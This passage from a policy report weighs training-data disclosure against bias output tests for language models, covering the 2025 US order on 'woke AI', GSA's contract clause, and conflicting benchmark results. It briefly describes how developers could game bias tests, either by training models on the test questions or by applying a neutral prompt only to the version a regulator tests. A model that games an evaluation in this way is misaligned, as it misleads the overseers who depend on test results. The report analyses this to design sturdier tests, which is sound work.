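| Annotators' instructions and the written specification of intended values | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Results of standard output tests | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| The data itself, to vetted researchers | High | High | High | Low | High | Medium |

A developer can easily calculate how much of its training data is in each language, and a regulator with samples of the data can check the figures, but machine translation makes it easy to inflate a language's share (see section 4). Regional shares are much less reliable because developers can't tell where most documents come from. The larger problem is that nobody has shown that modest changes in language or regional shares affect a model's values (see section 8).

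Annotators' backgrounds are harder to check, because regulators would have to rely largely on what annotators report about themselves. These backgrounds also seem to matter less than one might expect. Models that researchers trained on different groups' ratings differed by 5 percentage points or less (see section 9). A developer could also hire a diverse group of annotators for a small project and use an AI model for most of the ratings.

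Instructions and specifications reveal more about what a developer is trying to achieve. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has used in training since early 2024. One is to respect "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models whose advice to the newly married woman in section 1 leaned away from traditional values. Publishing the trait gives critics a standard to hold Anthropic to, even if the model doesn't always meet it.

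The effect of written aims also depends on the subject. In one set of runs by Bhatia and colleagues, preference training towards opposing answers raised their probability by 0.68 on abortion but by only 0.10 on family and relationships. A regulator could obtain the real instructions but would struggle to confirm how far training had followed them.

Output tests are easier to check because outsiders can rerun them. They also measure the bias directly, so a regulator doesn't need to know which stage of training caused it. But the tests have to cover the languages people use. Bladon and Bent found that the chat version of Mistral 7B disfavored France when asked in English (−1.46 in log-odds) and favored it when asked in French (+0.45). The size of the difference is uncertain because the model rarely chose either of the permitted answers in English. A rule requiring output tests is also the most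 likely to lose in court, since a developer may have to report its own model as biased by a standard it disputes.

Researchers with access to the data could study everything the other rules cover, and developers would find it hard to mislead them. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by letting approved researchers request data from very large online platforms. But somebody would have to vet the researchers, protect trade secrets and personal data, and provide computers that can search trillions of words. Access would also put no pressure on a developer until researchers published their findings.

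### An illustrative calculation

Section 1 listed five steps between a disclosure and a less biased model. The probabilities below are invented to show how those steps combine. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have.

| Step | Language shares | Output tests |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure is specific and true | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| An intermediary reads and understands it | 0.6 | 0.8 |
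| That reader puts real pressure on the developer | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The developer changes the data (for language shares) or the model (for output tests) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The change noticeably reduces bias in everyday advice | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All five steps succeed | 0.0084 (0.8%) | 0.0768 (7.7%) |

The main limit on a rule requiring disclosure of language shares is the last step, whether more text in a language changes the model's advice. If that step were certain, the rule's chance of success would rise from 0.8% to 8.4%, compared with only 1.4% if every intermediary read and understood the figures.

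For output tests, the last step is again the weakest, but this time because a developer might train its model to do well on the test questions without changing the advice the model gives in ordinary conversation. The chance of success would rise to 19% if better scores always meant better advice, and to 15% if readers always put real pressure on developers, so pressure matters almost as much.

Someone who thinks the makeup of the corpus matters more can raise the 0.1, but with everything else unchanged, it would have to reach 0.91 before language shares did as well as output tests. The calculation leaves out how large each improvement would be. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as less biased, which the American experience gives good reason to doubt.

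### The US government's attempt to buy unbiased AI

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means, among other things, that developers don't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

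The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on December 11, 2025, told agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data.

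None of these is a test of bias. An agency may ask for the results of a vendor's own bias tests, but it doesn't have to. The guidance is therefore weaker than described in the news report mentioned in section 3, according to which vendors would have to measure political bias. It also calls for very little information about composition. Agencies may ask which training took place outside the United States, but Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the guidance doesn't request the sources of the data.

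Hickok, whose organization campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, also objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that users' complaints go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies must add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts.

An agency can cancel a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but some of these contracts paid vendors almost nothing. According to Hickok, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI had a $1 contract. The companies presumably cared more about future sales and staying on good terms with the administration than about this revenue.

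The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists drafts in January, March and June. Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the principles, among other things.

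In the final version, which took effect on October 19, GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritize accuracy and objectivity. They have seven days to tell the government about any change that materially increases bias. The government can also run its own automated tests and suspend a model at any time.

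By late 2026, the government had weakened the general demand for neutrality but kept the right to test outputs itself. The executive order still applies, and vendors still have to provide documentation tied to the order's principles if an agency asks.

### Did the pressure change the models?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political bias tests within four months of the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1 for faults such as offering personal political opinions or covering only one side.

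OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The worst-case scores for two earlier models were 0.107 and 0.138, so a 30% cut is a drop of about 0.03 or 0.04 on the full scale. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias, but most replies aren't about politics. If one in 1,000 replies were political, up to a tenth of those could be biased.

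Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering one topic from opposing sides, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each model helped both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic gave its own models their usual background instructions but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none.

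It is unclear whether the order prompted Anthropic's test, although the timing fits and Fortune (2025) placed the test in the context of the new purchasing rules and complaints about bias.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training models on traits related to political balance |
| February 2025 | Anthropic starts reporting a political bias assessment for each model |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order |
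| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| October 9, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test |
| November 13, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its automated test |
| December 11, 2025 | OMB issues its guidance |
| March 11, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies |
| October 19, 2026 | GSA's clause takes effect |

Anthropic was working on political balance well before the order. OpenAI released GPT-5 only 15 days after it, so the order can hardly explain most of the improvement OpenAI measured. OpenAI's post doesn't mention the order and describes the test as a way to check models against the company's own specification. Companies may still have anticipated the pressure, since Trump returned to office in January 2025, but Anthropic's earliest work began before then.

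The companies may also have influenced the government. OMB gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test a month after Anthropic published such a test.

Tests by outsiders found little change in the models' answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared seven chatbots' results on two political quizzes in late 2025 with a 2024 analysis. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left, and only Grok had clearly moved right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer much more often than the previous version, and Gemini consistently refused, which makes a change in their leanings harder to detect.

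In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six models. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that is unlikely to win federal contracts, so if the order had pushed American vendors to the right, we might expect OpenAI's model to lean left less than DeepSeek's. The comparison is crude because the two models could have started from different positions.

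We therefore can't tell whether the order had any effect. It may have encouraged companies to publish their tests when they did, but there is no good evidence that it made any model less biased. A better study would ask successive versions of each model the same questions, using old versions that are still available, and compare developers that sell to the government with those that don't. The order was also a weak test of output disclosure because the guidance never required vendors to publish comparable results.

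### Why bias tests disagree

A standard test would need a definition of a balanced answer, and existing tests give very different results. The company Vetto ran conversations of 26 to 30 messages in which a simulated user with particular political views kept pressing each model. Four of the models were the same versions the Washington Post had tested.

| Model | Washington Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Vetto: conversations judged neutral on one attempt |
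|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

Gemini was the most balanced model in the Post's test and the least neutral in Vetto's. Both results could be right, because a model can present both sides of a single question and still give in to a user who argues for half an hour. Vetto found this kind of drift to be the most common failure. Buyers who saw only one of the tests would choose different models depending on which one they saw.

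Anthropic's test measures something different. A model that writes equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans on request can score high on it and still recommend one side's policy when a user asks which is better.

The choice of country also matters, because a model that leans left by American standards can be moderate by Swedish ones. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven of them fell between 19 and 39. But Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models landed near the center when compared with Sweden's political parties. The Swedish study used about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, including opinion pieces and social media posts, so its result doesn't depend on a few oddly worded questions.

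Forced choices produce the most dramatic results. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its developer interface and that ChatGPT users would get different answers.

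The models in Convovo's test also searched the web. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the social network X for 41%. A search tool can therefore affect a model's answers in ways that no description of its training data would reveal. An output test can detect this effect, but only if it covers the product as people use it. OpenAI, for example, left web search out of its own test.

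Developers can also change outputs quickly. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral. Applying such a change for every user reduces the bias, but a developer could game the rule by applying it only to the version that the regulator tests.

Brookings complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed too little about their tests for outsiders to judge them. That criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions. But releasing every question lets developers train on them. A regulator could publish the method and each year's used questions, then write new ones on the same topics for the next round.

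### Governments can impose their own slant

Whoever chooses the questions and the scoring can define their own opinions as neutral. Brookings notes that the 2025 order's description of ideological bias includes "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A model that accurately described research on unconscious bias might count as ideological under that order, and a different government could list the opposite views.

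The order alarmed Democrats, who feared that AI would start to tilt right (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). That hasn't happened in most models. But the government may enforce its rule against only one side. Hickok's organization and others told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing answers that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' arguments. As of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok.

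The new purchasing clause leaves a similar opening. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still use the clause to coerce vendors, though less easily than under earlier drafts. Both spoke to Will for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026).

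This is a serious objection to output tests, and it applies less to publishing facts about a corpus. But leaving everything to the companies isn't neutral, because their owners have opinions too. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered low birth rates instead. Regular output tests would at least reveal changes like this.

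The danger is smaller if a rule requires developers to publish results but sets no pass mark. An independent body could choose the questions, and developers could report how their models' answers compare with those of several populations, so that no government's idea of the center becomes the official one. A hostile government could still punish companies whose results it disliked, which is a good reason to separate the power to set the test from the power to award contracts.

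### Have fully open models been less biased?

Developers of fully open models publish their training data, but there is little evidence so far that this openness gives their models less value bias than others. OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia all have public pre-training data, and their answers generally follow its left-leaning tilt (see section 8). OLMo 3's fine-tuning data is also public and is even more lopsided.

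Apertus, the Swiss model trained on more than 1,000 languages, would be a more interesting case, but none of the studies described here measured its values. Ceron and colleagues report that its 8-billion-parameter version shares two large datasets with OLMo 3, so it has probably learned from some of the same unbalanced text. Its wider range of languages could have offset this.

Releasing a model for download while keeping its training data private has not been associated with low bias either. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Llama 4 were both released this way. V4 Pro was among the most one-sided models in the Post's test, and Llama 4 scored worst in Anthropic's.

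GSA's clause distinguishes between these two kinds of openness. It defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all public, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors who use such models don't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to their subcontractors. This gives developers a small reason, unrelated to bias, to publish their data.

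A simple comparison of open and closed models couldn't show whether disclosure reduces value bias, because fully open models also tend to be smaller and to come from universities and nonprofits. Following one developer over time would be more informative. The imbalance in OLMo 3's data is now publicly known, so researchers could check whether its developers correct it in a later version and, if they do, whether the new model responds differently to the same policy statements.

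### What composition disclosure offers even if developers ignore it

The best case for publishing composition is that researchers need to know what went into a model to find out why it is biased. This benefit doesn't depend on developers reacting. Researchers have few models to work with. Ceron and colleagues found only three suitable model families, and only one of them, OLMo 3, had usable post-training data. Other open models shared too many datasets with OLMo 3. Ceron and colleagues therefore argue that governments should require more transparency about data.

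However, their study needed the documents themselves. They could not have counted left-leaning articles from a table showing that a corpus was 93% English, so their argument supports giving researchers access to the data more than it supports publishing shares. Published shares would be more useful alongside output tests. If 40 developers reported how much Hindi they had used and how closely their models' advice matched opinion in India, researchers could see whether the two rise together. Other differences between the models would make the result harder to interpret, but researchers could use it to design better experiments.

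Regional developers would benefit more directly. Suppose a team in Kenya wants to build an assistant on top of an existing model. One candidate was trained on 2 billion tokens of distinct Swahili text and another on 200 million, mostly religious. If this were disclosed, the team could choose the better starting point and collect the missing news and conversation. The assistant might then give its users better advice, even if the original developer changed nothing. Bender and Friedman had this use in mind in 2018, and it requires disclosing the amount and type of text in each language as well as its share.

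Composition figures would also help governments write better rules later. Developers and regulators would have to agree on how to count languages, and they would learn what to fix from mistakes in the first version. The EU could start with its existing form. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend more structured questions, links from modified models to the summaries of their base models, and a central website for the summaries. They also want developers to say when they have no information, so that readers can tell a missing answer from a "no".

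These changes would cost little, and making them now would give researchers a baseline for judging later rules. Researchers could measure how Chile's warning labels changed breakfast cereals because they had nutrition tables from before the law. Without comparable figures for today's models, nobody will be able to tell whether a stricter rule in 2030 changed what data developers train on.
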